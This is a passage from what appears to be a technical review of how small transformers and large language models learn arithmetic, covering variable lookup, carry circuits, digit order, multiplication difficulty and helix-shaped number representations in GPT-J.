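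*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows how much equivalent problems in the training data can inflate test accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers to apply a sequence of string operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, and to give only the final output. Different sequences of operations often produce the same output. The networks appeared to generalise to new sequences when the training data contained equivalent ones. When Pruthi and colleagues put each group of equivalent sequences entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, accuracy dropped to near zero.

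By this standard, the removal of number pairs in *Assign and Add* is well designed. It excludes the most obvious equivalents, those with letters in place of numbers, and the bound above limits the effect of mirror images. The test with letter positions is weaker evidence of generalisation, because every problem in it has an equivalent with the operands reversed.

The network also had to be trained on problems with two letters. Exoo and colleagues varied how often these appeared in training, and the network generalised to all of them only when there was at least about one for every five number-only problems. Even a network with a working lookup and a working adder needs these examples, because looking up two letters at once is a new task for the second attention layer. The equals sign then carries two labels and must attend about equally to the two assigned numbers, since an uneven mixture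 would give the adder the wrong input.

### The order of learning

The network learned to add before it learned to look up letters. Exoo and colleagues tracked its parts separately during training and found three phases:

| Training steps | Change inside the network | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 5,000 | The MLP learns to add, and assigned numbers begin to pick up their letters | Number-only problems become nearly perfect |
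| 5,300 to 5,400 | The equals sign starts to read letter operands, and layer 2 starts to match labels | Problems with letters improve abruptly |
| 14,500 to 16,000 | The equals sign reads the letter b as strongly as other letters | Letters in new slots catch up with the rest |

The network learns addition before variable lookup, even though it does the lookup first when solving a problem. One reason is that number-only problems train addition without requiring any lookup. No problems train lookup alone, because retrieving 17 for f helps the network reach the answer only if it can also add 17 to another number.

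Transformers learn some other arithmetic tasks in a less orderly sequence. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues trained transformers to decide which of two four-digit numbers is larger, or whether they are equal. The networks learned the parts of this task in parallel, and the parts interfered with each other. They first learned to compare the thousands digits. Around step 200, they began to answer "equal" when the other digits matched and temporarily got worse at pairs that differed only in the thousands. Zhao and colleagues argue that networks first learn whatever correlation is easiest to find in the training data, regardless of the order a person would follow. The same argument could explain why *Assign and Add* produces such clear phases, since the network can find no easy correlation in problems with letters until its adder works.

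If so, the order depends on the mix of training problems. Ramesh and colleagues saw this in networks that apply several functions in a row. Networks trained mostly on single functions learned short combinations before long ones. Those trained on 25 random combinations learned long ones first, and those trained on 50 showed no clear order.

The late repair in the third phase concerns only the letter b. At step 14,500, the network failed on every two-letter problem with b as the second operand. In layer 1, the equals sign attended less to b than to other letters, so the equals sign position had only a weak label for b, and layer 2 failed to find the assigned number. As attention to b increased, label matching and accuracy improved.

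This failure also shows that the equals sign's attention to an operand depends on the letter in the slot as well as the slot's position. Before the jump at step 5,300, the equals sign attended only to operands that were numbers.

In a second training run, the same late improvement occurred for k as the first operand. The paper doesn't list the barred letters for that run. If the generator barred k from the first slot, this would support the view that the network is slow to handle letters in slots where it hasn't seen them. Even then, barring a letter from a slot would not be enough to cause the failure, because the generator barred both a and b in the first run, and Exoo and colleagues trace the whole deficit to b. Why only one letter is affected is unknown. The detailed analysis of weights and phases covers only the first run, so the second mainly confirms that there are two jumps and that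 their timing varies.

### What the theorem proves

Exoo and colleagues also prove that a single step of training can create the label matching in layer 2. The proof concerns a simplified network and makes several assumptions:

- Layer 1 already works, so the assigned number and the equals sign both carry the letter's label.
- The adder already works. It squares its inputs and has exact Fourier weights.
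- The vectors for numbers, letters, labels and positions are all at right angles to each other.
- Each problem has one assignment, and asks for the sum of that letter and a number.
- The equals sign initially gives a fixed share of its attention to the number operand and only a little to each other position.
- The logits are small at first, so all answers start out almost equally likely.

Suppose the letter v is assigned the value n and the task is to compute v + m. The equals sign already attends to m. It also attends a little to n, which slightly raises the logit of the right answer, n + m. More attention to n would raise that logit further, so training increases the attention score of n's position.

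The update can tie this increase to the number n, the position itself or the label v, since all three are present at that position. Across many problems, the number and the position vary independently of the information at the equals sign, so their effects largely average out. The label at the assigned number always matches the label at the equals sign, so the update strengthens the connection between matching labels for every letter at once.

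It also raises the scores of assigned numbers with other labels. With the step size in the theorem, a matching label adds 2 to the score and any other label adds 1. The softmax then gives the right number about 2.7 times as much weight as each distractor, so attention favors the right number, but much less sharply than in the trained network. Exoo and colleagues expect further training on problems with several assignments to weaken this side effect.

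The theorem applies best when there are many more numbers and positions than letters. The experiment has 59 numbers, but only 16 positions for 12 letters, so the approximation may be poor. The assumption about layer 1 doesn't match the experiment either. Just before the jump at step 5,300, the equals sign did not yet attend to letter operands in layer 1, so it had no useful label to match. The proof shows how the second half of the lookup can form once the first half exists, but in the run the missing parts of both halves appeared within the same 100 steps.

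### Other ways of combining operations

The lookup in *Assign and Add* always comes before the addition, and the layers that perform them are in the same order. Experiments by Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this matching order helps a great deal. Networks trained to write out the result after each of five functions needed only 30 to 100 combinations to generalise to almost all 3,125. Networks that gave only the final result failed on new combinations even after training on 2,000 others.

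A network that gives only the final result has to apply all the functions in one pass through its layers. If an early layer computes F and a later layer computes G, the network can apply F and then G, but to apply G and then F it needs a second copy of F in a layer after G. A network that writes out each result starts again from the first layer for the next function, so it needs only one copy of each. A single-layer network succeeded in that format, and its attention maps and readouts suggest that attention selects the next function and the symbol to apply it to, while the MLP computes the result. Exoo and colleagues found a similar division between attention and the MLP, but their network could not add two numbers and then use the sum in a lookup, because no attention layer follows its MLP.

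Direct answers did work in one experiment by Ramesh and colleagues. Each problem combined one of 25 ways to reorder the symbols with one of 25 ways to replace each symbol with another. Training on 250 of the 625 combinations was enough for the model to generalise to the rest. The researchers suspect this worked because reordering changes only the symbols' positions, while replacement changes only which symbols fill them.

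Pruthi and colleagues argue that direct answers succeed mainly when the test repeats functions from training in another form. That can't explain this experiment, because all 625 combinations are different functions. A network can apparently learn to combine two operations in one pass if they don't interfere with each other and always occupy the same places in the sequence. Lookup and addition also meet these conditions. The lookup determines which numbers reach the adder, and the adder works the same way wherever they came from.

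Xu's marker task does not require matching names, and networks without MLPs learned it, so attention can compute at least small modular sums. With similar amounts of training, networks with MLPs generalised worse on it. The MLP in *Assign and Add* may do the adding partly because a single head per layer leaves attention little capacity to do so.

Xu found that three or four directions accounted for 90% of the variation in each attention matrix between checkpoints. The number of directions was similar across random starts, though the directions varied. A long random walk in a space with thousands of dimensions needs only about six directions to reach 90%, so three or four is less striking than it sounds. In preliminary experiments, modular multiplication took four to six, which is hard to distinguish from a random walk.

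Xu used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features, and found a few features that closely tracked the number or positions of the markers. Setting them to zero barely changed the accuracy, so sparse autoencoders, like probes, can find information that the network does not depend on for the calculation.

Xu describes the success of mixed training on one to four markers as compositional generalisation, but the comparison covers only lengths in the training data. Exoo and colleagues also mixed their problem types, and didn't test training on number-only problems first and then switching to problems with letters. That order might have avoided the forgetting Xu saw in staged training, since both types use the same adder.

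Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a network that combines operations without any arithmetic. Each input defines some symbols and gives examples of functions, and the network has to apply a function to new symbols:

```
A = red    B = blue    D = pink
B S D = pink blue pink
A S B = ?
```

In the example, S outputs its right-hand symbol, then the left-hand one, then the right-hand one again, so the answer is blue, red, blue. The network has a two-layer encoder that reads the input and a two-layer decoder that writes the answer. It got 94% of new problems right.

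Tang and colleagues traced the method through the network's attention heads. The network first labels each colour in the worked example with the position of its symbol on the left, so both pinks are labelled "third" because D is third in `B S D`. It then labels the colours of the new symbols by their positions in the question, which makes blue "third" and red "first". To write each word of the answer, the decoder takes the label of the next colour in the example and finds the new colour with the same label. Exoo and colleagues' network also matches labels, but it uses letters as labels instead of positions in the template.

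To test the explanation, Tang and colleagues swapped the place labels of the two new symbols inside the network. Attention in the main output head switched to the other colour, as predicted. The network's accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads do some of the same work. A second network with more layers and longer problems had a similar circuit.

They also moved the function symbol to the front, so that `A S B` became `S A B`, and accuracy dropped to chance. The symbols and the function were the same, but the network had been trained only with the function in second place. The same kind of format change would show how far the network in *Assign and Add* depends on positions 13 and 14.

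## Numbers written digit by digit: carries, digit order and length

A network that gives every number its own token can only add numbers it has tokens for. Ten tokens, one for each digit, are enough to write any number, but operands and answers are then spread over several tokens. The network has to produce the answer one digit at a time, and each digit may depend on a carry from the columns to its right.

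In 457 + 568 = 1025, the columns add up to 15, 11 and 9 from right to left. The answer has a thousands digit only because the hundreds column receives a carry from the tens. Sometimes the first digit depends on the last column. For example, 457 + 548 is 1005, but 451 + 548 is 999, so changing the 7 to a 1 changes every digit of the answer.

A language model normally writes the leading digit first. Reversing the answer puts the units first. These are the digits at each step for 457 + 568:

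| Step | Plain order | What determines the digit | Reversed order | What determines the digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 + 5 = 9, and the tens carry | 5 | 7 + 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 + 5, plus the carry from the tens | 2 | 5 + 6, plus the carry from the units |
| 3 | 2 | 5 + 6, plus the carry from the units | 0 | 4 + 5, plus the carry from the tens |
| 4 | 5 | 7 + 8 | 1 | the carry from the hundreds |

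In reversed order, each carry comes from the column the network has just finished, and that column's two operand digits and answer digit are enough to work it out. For example, a tens column with operand digits 5 and 6 and answer digit 2 must have carried. Each step therefore depends on at most five digits, however long the numbers are.

In plain order, the carry into a column can start any number of columns to the right. A column that sums to 10 or more always carries, and one that sums to 8 or less never does. A column that sums to 9 carries only if it receives a carry. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs sum to 9, so with random digits the carry into a column depends on more than the next column to the right in 10% of cases, and on more than the next two in 1%. A network that ignores distant columns therefore makes few mistakes, and learning to use them would reduce its errors only slightly.

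### Formats that made addition easier to learn

Nogueira and colleagues trained the language model T5 on sets of 1,000 addition problems in different notations. T5 splits ordinary numerals irregularly. For example, it might split 132 into 1 and 32, but 232 into 23 and 2. With ordinary numerals, the model barely learned to add two-digit numbers and got no five-digit problems right. It did much better on short numbers when spaces separated the digits, but its accuracy fell to zero at 15 digits.

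The best notations put a position marker after each digit, so that 832 became `8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0`. The model could then match digits of the same place by comparing their markers instead of counting how many digits followed. Accuracy was close to 100% up to 15 digits, and the researchers report success with up to 60 digits. But every notation reached at least 97% with enough training data, so the markers mainly reduced the number of examples the model needed.

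Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, started from random weights, with a network of about 10.6 million parameters that reads and writes one character at a time. They compared four formats. Three of them look roughly like this for 457 + 568:

```
plain                   457+568=1025
reversed                $457+568=5201$
simplified scratchpad   A->5, C->1   A->2, C->1   A->0, C->1   1025
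```

A scratchpad is a set of intermediate steps the network writes before its answer. In these steps, A is the answer digit for one column and C is the carry. The fourth format, a detailed scratchpad, also lists the remaining digits at each step.

The network never reached 100% accuracy in the plain format. It did in the other three, and it needed fewer examples when the format was more detailed, although those examples were longer.

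Random sampling of numbers up to 999 produces few short numbers and few problems with no carries or three carries. Lee and colleagues instead built a balanced set of 10,000 problems that included all 100 single-digit sums, 900 two-digit problems and 9,000 three-digit ones, with about 2,500 problems for each possible number of carries. Training on this set improved accuracy on every problem type they tested.

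Accuracy often jumped from near zero to 100% once the training set reached a certain size. Lee and colleagues connect this jump to the structure of the addition table. Every entry is the sum of a row number and a column number, so a small share of the entries determines all the others. Methods that fill in missing entries of such tables also succeed abruptly once enough entries are known. But the networks generalised better than these methods, so the comparison explains only part of the networks' behaviour.

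### A one-layer circuit for carrying

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies how a one-layer network with three attention heads adds numbers with their digits in plain order. The network adds two five-digit numbers and always writes six answer digits, with a leading zero if necessary. Its training included fewer than two million of the 10 billion possible problems, so it can't have memorised the answers.

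Quirke and Barez replaced the residual stream with its average at one position at a time. This had no effect at positions before the equals sign. The network computes the whole answer in six steps, starting at the equals sign, and removing the attention heads at one of these steps mostly caused errors in a single answer digit. The network therefore calculates each answer digit largely separately.

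For a digit in the middle of the answer, the three heads read three neighbouring columns. The table applies their description to the thousands digit of two problems, with both operands padded to five digits:

| Head | Column | Possible results | 00457 + 00568 | 00457 + 00548 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Thousands | Sum of the two digits, wrapping at 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Hundreds | Carry, sum of 9, or neither | Sum of 9 | Sum of 9 |
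| First | Tens | Carry or no carry | Carry | No carry |
| Thousands digit | | | 1 (correct) | 0 (should be 1) |

In the first problem, the tens column produces a carry, and the hundreds column passes it on because its digits sum to 9. In the second, the hundreds and tens columns both sum to 9, so the carry has to come from the units, which none of the three heads reads at this step.

The heads can produce 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations of results, and each combination determines one answer digit. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP stores these combinations as a lookup table, but they didn't test this. When they removed the third head on problems without carries, the loss rose from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. This is good evidence that the third head adds the digits, but problems without carries can't show what the other two do.

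Better evidence for the carry heads comes from the prediction that a circuit reading only three columns should fail when a carry has to pass through two or more columns that sum to 9. The network handled problems like 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one such column, but was unreliable on problems like 445 + 555, where it passes through two. In random five-digit addition, a carry passes through at least two such columns in 1.35% of problems. (The carry can start in any of the last three columns, 45% of digit pairs produce a carry, and each of the next two columns has a 10% chance of summing to 9.) *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, a follow-up from a team that includes both researchers, reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer network, which fits this rate.

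The two papers differ on the details of the failure. The follow-up gives 0901 as the one-layer network's output for 555 + 446, which is 1001. The circuit in the table would output 0001, because it uses the carry from the units when computing the hundreds digit. A network that used only the column immediately to the right to determine each carry would output 0901. The example may be a simplification, or the first head may be less reliable than the original paper suggests.

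### Carries through a run of nines

Adding a second layer fixed the problem, while adding more heads to the single layer or training on more problems with long carries did not. The follow-up covers 46 networks, most with two or three layers, that add, subtract or do both. Of these, 29 gave fewer than ten wrong answers in a million. About 60% of their training problems were deliberately hard cases, since long carries are rare in random data.

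The paper proposes a method that works from left to right. Each column gets one of three values: yes if it carries by itself, no if it can't carry, and uncertain if it sums to 9. The network then combines neighbouring columns with a simple rule. If the left column is uncertain, the result is the value of the right one, and otherwise the left value stands. For 457 + 548:

```
hundreds   4 + 5 = 9    uncertain
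tens       5 + 4 = 9    uncertain    hundreds and tens together: uncertain
units      7 + 8 = 15   yes          all three together: yes
```

The answer therefore starts with 1. The units column can't be uncertain because it never receives a carry, so a sum of 9 there produces no carry. Subtraction works in much the same way with borrowing, where a column is uncertain if its two digits are equal.

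An automated search found all the parts this method requires in each of the 27 accurate networks that can add. The researchers then studied four of the networks with activation patching. When a patch changed only the carry that decided an answer digit, that digit changed as predicted. Similar patches that left the carry the same did not have this effect. In a five-digit network, the researchers kept 48 of 152 nodes, each a head or MLP at one position, and replaced the rest with their average values. The network retained 94% of its original accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random nodes. When they replaced the other nodes with values from other problems, which is a harsher test, it retained 62%.

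As described, the method resolves every carry by the equals sign, but probes found the resolved carry only when the network was about to write the digit that depended on it. Several heads supply the same carry, so no single head is necessary, and the researchers couldn't establish which part of the network selects the column that determines the carry. Still, *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) also found that different layers in small networks handle different parts of the calculation, with a second layer that groups problems by whether a digit needs a carry.

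Addition and subtraction can share these parts. The researchers trained a larger network on both operations, starting from the weights of an addition network. Of the 48 nodes taken from the addition network, 42 were still used for addition and 40 were used for subtraction with a positive answer. A single node often did the digit calculation for both operations.

### The order in which networks learn the digits

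A network doesn't necessarily learn digits in the order it writes them. Zhao and colleagues trained a network about the same size as Lee and colleagues' to add four numbers from 0 to 999. It learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. The order of learning was the same with reversed output, which follows the right-to-left order in which people add, so the network learned its last output token first. The order also stayed the same with two other arrangements of the output digits, and when the digits of the operands were reversed.

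Zhao and colleagues explain the order by what information a single input digit gives about the answer. One digit in a column gives no information about the answer digit by itself, just as a single operand gives none in modular addition, but it does once we know whether the column carried. For example, if a column has two digits and one of them is 3, the answer digit must be 0, 1 or 2 if the column carried, and 3 to 9 if it didn't. With four operands the ranges overlap, but knowing the carry still makes each digit informative.

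Each answer digit contains information about the carry out of the column to its right. The thousands digit is the only answer digit that correlates with a single input digit without any information about carries, because a large leading digit in any operand makes a large total more likely. Once the network can predict the thousands digit, it has some information about the carry out of the hundreds, which makes the input digits in the hundreds column useful for predicting that column's answer digit. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on each input digit. These dependencies appeared from left to right, at the same time as the loss dropped for the corresponding answer digits.

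The researchers also tested the explanation by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. With reversed output, the network then learned none of the other digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Random labels could have disrupted training in some other way, so they repeated the experiment with correct answers but no training signal from the thousands digit. Error rates for the other three digits stayed near 90%, the level of guessing, even though those digits come before the thousands digit in the output and a person could calculate them without it.

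The lower digits depend less on each other. With a random tens digit, the network still learned the units, even though the tens digit normally contains information about the carry out of the units. In plain order, a random hundreds digit only slowed learning of the tens, which took about 125,000 steps instead of 25,000. The explanation fits the start of training well, but networks seem to have other ways to learn the later digits.

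The left-to-right order also appeared in networks with 20 and 100 million parameters and in Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the task. Scratchpads that split the operands into hundreds, tens and units changed the course of training but did not produce the human order.

Reversing the output digits helped Lee and colleagues' network, but Zhao and colleagues' network learned faster with the digits in plain order. Lee and colleagues mostly added two numbers and balanced their training data, while Zhao and colleagues added four numbers drawn uniformly at random. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Reversal makes each step simpler to calculate, but it doesn't make individual input digits more informative, so it may help less when the network has to discover the calculation from random examples.

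### Multiplication by one digit, comparison and sorting

Zhao and colleagues trained another network to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. It learned the units digit of the answer early and the other digits from left to right. In multiplication, unlike in addition, knowing one input digit can narrow down the units digit of the answer. If the single-digit multiplier is 5, for example, the answer must end in 0 or 5.

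The temporary interference between skills seen in the comparison task lasted longer in sorting, where the network had to order four numbers of three or four digits each. The network first learned to tell long numbers from short ones, then to rank the digits in all four places at about the same time. Many of its errors were numbers that weren't in the input but combined parts of two that were.

To test whether competing skills caused these errors, the researchers wrote two groups of problems:

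| Group | Example | Do the last digits agree with the order of the middle two numbers? | Mixed-up numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 1000, 6582, 6689, 9999 | Yes, 2 is smaller than 9 | 3.61% |
| Conflicting | 1000, 6589, 6682, 9999 | No, 9 is larger than 2 | 6.63% |

In the conflicting example, swapping the last digits gives 6582 and 6689, as if the network had sorted those digits separately. The rates are averages over the last ten checkpoints, with standard deviations of about half a percentage point, so the difference is probably not noise from a single checkpoint. Both groups were harder than the ordinary test problems, where the total error rate was 1.7%. Zhao and colleagues call the general pattern shattered compositionality. They didn't examine the network's weights or activations, so the evidence that separate skills compete comes only from its errors.

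### Numbers longer than those in training

Length generalisation means solving problems longer than any seen in training. The columns in a long sum work like those in a short one, so a network that had learned the procedure should be able to apply it to more columns. Nogueira and colleagues found that even models with three billion parameters failed to generalise this way, and position markers didn't help. Lee and colleagues' networks also failed on longer numbers, and they had trouble with a length left out of the training data even though that data included both shorter and longer numbers.

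Fixed positions are one reason models fail on numbers longer than those in training. In `457+568=`, the units digits are at positions 2 and 6, counting from 0. When both numbers have five digits, the units digits are at positions 4 and 10, so an attention head that has learned to pair positions 2 and 6 will pair the wrong digits. In a learned position table, the vectors for positions beyond the longest training example are also never trained, so they stay random. Storing relative distances doesn't solve the pairing problem, because the distance between the units digits grows from 4 to 6.

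*Position Coupling* (2024) changes the numbering so that related digits share a position ID. For example, all units digits could have ID 1 and all tens digits ID 2:

```
token   4  5  7  +  5  6  8  =  5  2  0  1
ID      3  2  1     3  2  1     1  2  3  4
```

An attention head can then find the relevant digits by matching IDs, and the same rule applies to numbers of any length. Training must still include high IDs, which it can if the numbering starts from a random value in each problem. After training on numbers of up to 30 digits, networks with coupled positions added numbers of up to 200 digits almost perfectly.

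The paper also proves that a one-layer network with two heads can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its embeddings. The proof uses hand-constructed weights, so it doesn't show that training will find them. One layer was not enough for Quirke and Barez's network, but that network wrote the leading digit first. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* describes position coupling as a way to align the computation with the direction in which carries travel. In that direction, no step depends on digits far ahead.

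The drawback is that someone must work out which digits belong together before the problem is given to the network. This is easy in a template with two operands. *Position Coupling* extends the method to multiplication by a two-digit number and to some other tasks, but each task needs its own numbering. For a sum in the middle of a paragraph, a program would first have to find the operands.

More recent work on carrying doesn't remove this limitation. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* finds its carry circuits in separate networks for each number of digits, and doesn't test them on longer numbers. The networks share a method, which shows that training can find the same solution at many lengths, but not that one network can apply it to all of them.

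Zhao and colleagues tried two relative position encodings, and with both, the network still hadn't learned the units digit after more than two million steps. They also tested encoder-only next-token prediction, in which every position can read the whole text so far and the network recalculates everything after each new token. Earlier work had reported that this design helps with longer inputs. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, it changed the later part of the learning order, with the units eventually overtaking the tens, but they didn't test whether this change is connected to better length generalisation.

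### Why multiplication of long numbers is harder

When two long numbers are multiplied, each column contains several products. If a₀ and b₀ are the units digits, a₁ and b₁ the tens and so on, column k contains every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k. Its total is the sum of these products plus the carry from the column before. The last digit of the total goes into the answer and the rest carries over. For 47 × 56:

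```
units      7×6            = 42            write 2, carry 4
tens       4×6 + 7×5 + 4  = 63            write 3, carry 6
hundreds   4×5 + 6        = 26            write 6, carry 2
thousands  2                              write 2
```

When two numbers are added, a carry is never more than 1, but in multiplication it can be much larger. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth column from the right has four digit products of its own and depends, through the carries, on the six products in the columns to its right. Writing the answer with the ones digit first makes the carries easier to follow, but the network still has to find all the pairs of digits to multiply for each column.

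Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer network with four heads per layer on multiplication problems, with the digits of every number reversed. It solved about 1% of them, even in the training set, so the problem was not just poor generalisation. The network first learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit of the product, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. A 12-layer network failed in the same way. Larger models can do better, and the paper cites a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95%.

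The same two-layer architecture reached 100% with implicit chain-of-thought training. At first, the training examples included written steps with partial products and running totals. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of these steps, until only the question and answer were left. The network therefore had to do progressively more of the calculation internally.

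Bai and colleagues found that each head in the network's first layer attends to a pair of digits, one from each operand, and stores what it reads at the current position. At the position of b₂, for example, one head reads a₁ and b₁ while another reads a₀ and b₂. When the network is about to write the third-lowest digit, heads in the second layer attend to the few positions that hold the pairs needed for it. As in *Assign and Add*, the heads only bring the two numbers together, so the calculation has to happen in the MLPs.

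The network represents digits with Fourier features. Just before the output, the even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits form another, parallel to it. Six Fourier terms account for 99% of the variance at that point and 84% in the embeddings. The 84% is weaker evidence than it seems, because six terms would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers.

To test their diagnosis, the researchers went back to training without written steps and added an objective that required two heads in the second layer to predict the column total, such as 42, 63 and 26 in the example above. This raised accuracy to 99%. The architecture can therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training fails to find it. But because the extra objective provides an important part of the method, the result doesn't show how a network could discover that part from answers alone.

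Fine-tuned language models have the same trouble with the middle digits. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on multiplication with three to five digits. Both models got the first and last digits right over 95% of the time, but on longer problems their accuracy on the middle digits dropped to about 10%, no better than guessing.

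Deng and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts they call subgroups, which predict one answer digit from a few input digits. They rate a subgroup by setting all the other input digits to zero and checking how often the result still has the right digit in that place. The units digits of the two inputs always determine the units digit of the answer. The leading digits of the inputs predict the first digit of the answer well but not perfectly. For example, 90 × 40 is 3,600, but 93 × 47 is 4,371. No small set of input digits predicts the middle digits well. The ratings follow the same U-shaped curve as the models' accuracy, and they conclude that language models learn a hierarchy of shortcuts instead of an algorithm.

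The accuracy curve alone can't establish this. The ratings come from the multiplication problems, not from anything inside the models, and any learner that starts with the easiest digits would produce a similar curve. Bai and colleagues' network with the extra objective also learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, yet its final attention patterns gathered the right pairs of digits for every column. Shortcuts probably explain the early stages in both cases, but a network that starts with them can still learn a general method.

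Written steps helped Deng and colleagues' models too. Accuracy was 73% without steps, 86% with standard long multiplication and 98% with Egyptian multiplication, which works by repeated doubling. The Egyptian method uses eight steps and long multiplication uses three, but the number of steps isn't the only factor, because a method based on repeated addition reached 91% with three.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that much of the difficulty comes from writing numbers in a single line. With the digit products in a two-dimensional grid, long multiplication needs only local steps, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This supports the view that layout matters more than model size. But the grid supplies the correct digit pairings, which Bai and colleagues' network could not learn from the answers alone.

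## Whether large language models use the same mechanisms

Small networks trained only on sums can use all their weights for arithmetic. Large language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text, so they may well use a different method. Two older studies still found similarities. Stolfo and colleagues (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models using Causal Mediation Analysis*, found the same broad flow of information as in *Assign and Add*, with attention heads bringing the operands to the last position and MLPs there producing the answer. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that addition in a version of GPT-2 depends on Fourier features. But the first study didn't establish how the MLPs combine the operands, and the second mainly examined a model with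 extra training on arithmetic.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for addition by rotation in three models with six to eight billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The prompt for GPT-J and Pythia was `Output ONLY a number. 36+59=`, and Llama's was similar. Every operand and answer is a single token in all three models. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. They analyzed GPT-J in the most detail.

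After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for numbers contain strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because that wave was also strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They also included the number's size, because ordinary numbers don't wrap around and the vectors have a component that grows roughly linearly with the number. The resulting formula describes each number by nine quantities: its size, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. With a single period, the formula would trace a helix, a circle that moves steadily along an axis, so they call the four-period version a generalised helix.

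The frequencies a network uses for modular addition depend on its random starting weights, while GPT-J's periods follow the decimal system. The circle with period 10 gives a number's last digit, and the circle with period 2 indicates whether it is odd or even. On the period-10 circle, 36 is at 6/10 of a turn and 59 is at 9/10. Adding these gives one and a half turns, which is the position of all numbers ending in 5.

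Suppose the model scored candidate answers as the small networks do, with all four circles counting equally. These would be the scores for 36 + 59:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 and 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 and 100 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 and 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
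| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, so the model would need the size component to exclude 195 and other distant numbers. Among nearby numbers, the strongest alternatives to the right answer are 10 away from it. GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. When it answered with a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether these errors were more common when the operands' last digits add up to more than 10, and found no significant difference. They conclude that GPT-J's difficulty is in turning the sum into logits, which have a strong period of 10 and a slight bias towards smaller numbers. The null result is weaker evidence than they suggest, but the pattern in the logits supports their explanation.

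They also suggest that a model uses circles, rather than just adding sizes along a line, because small errors in position on the line are enough to land on a neighbouring number, and the circles help to rule those neighbours out. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997). Yet for sums of up to 100, adding positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

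### Does GPT-J use the helix?

A formula can describe a model's activations well even if the model doesn't use the structure it describes. Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching to test whether the model uses their helix formula's structure. They ran a problem with a different first operand, replaced the vector at that operand with the one the formula gives for the original operand, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The real vector raised it by 8.34 at the best layer and the formula's vector by 7.21, or 86% as much. Nine directions chosen to capture the most variation raised it by only 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations altogether.

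The results were less clear for other tasks. The helix did almost as well as the real vector when the model subtracted 23 from a number. When the model multiplied by 1.5, the helix recovered only 66% of the effect, compared with 85% for the nine general directions. It also did slightly worse than those directions on `x-a=0, x=`, which only requires repeating a. Copying a number may depend on information about the token that is unrelated to its size or remainders.

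Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation from the operands through GPT-J's 28 layers. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two operands to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into logits. At some layers, the nine-term formula for a + b reproduced the effect of the last position's vector better than 27 general directions did.

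Kantamneni and Tegmark's results are good evidence that GPT-J represents the sum on a helix, but they don't show how the MLPs compute it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the same trigonometric identities as the small networks, but couldn't isolate that step. Their results also fit the Pizza algorithm, which likewise starts with numbers on circles and ends with scores that peak at a + b. Their title, "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition", would be literally true only if the model multiplied sines and cosines, and nobody has seen it do so.

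The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses additional methods, perhaps because it has gated MLPs, which multiply two versions of their input. But the rotation method needs products, so gating could equally have made that method easier to learn.

### Addition by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They gave four-token prompts, such as `226-68=`, to GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, always with single-token operands and answers.

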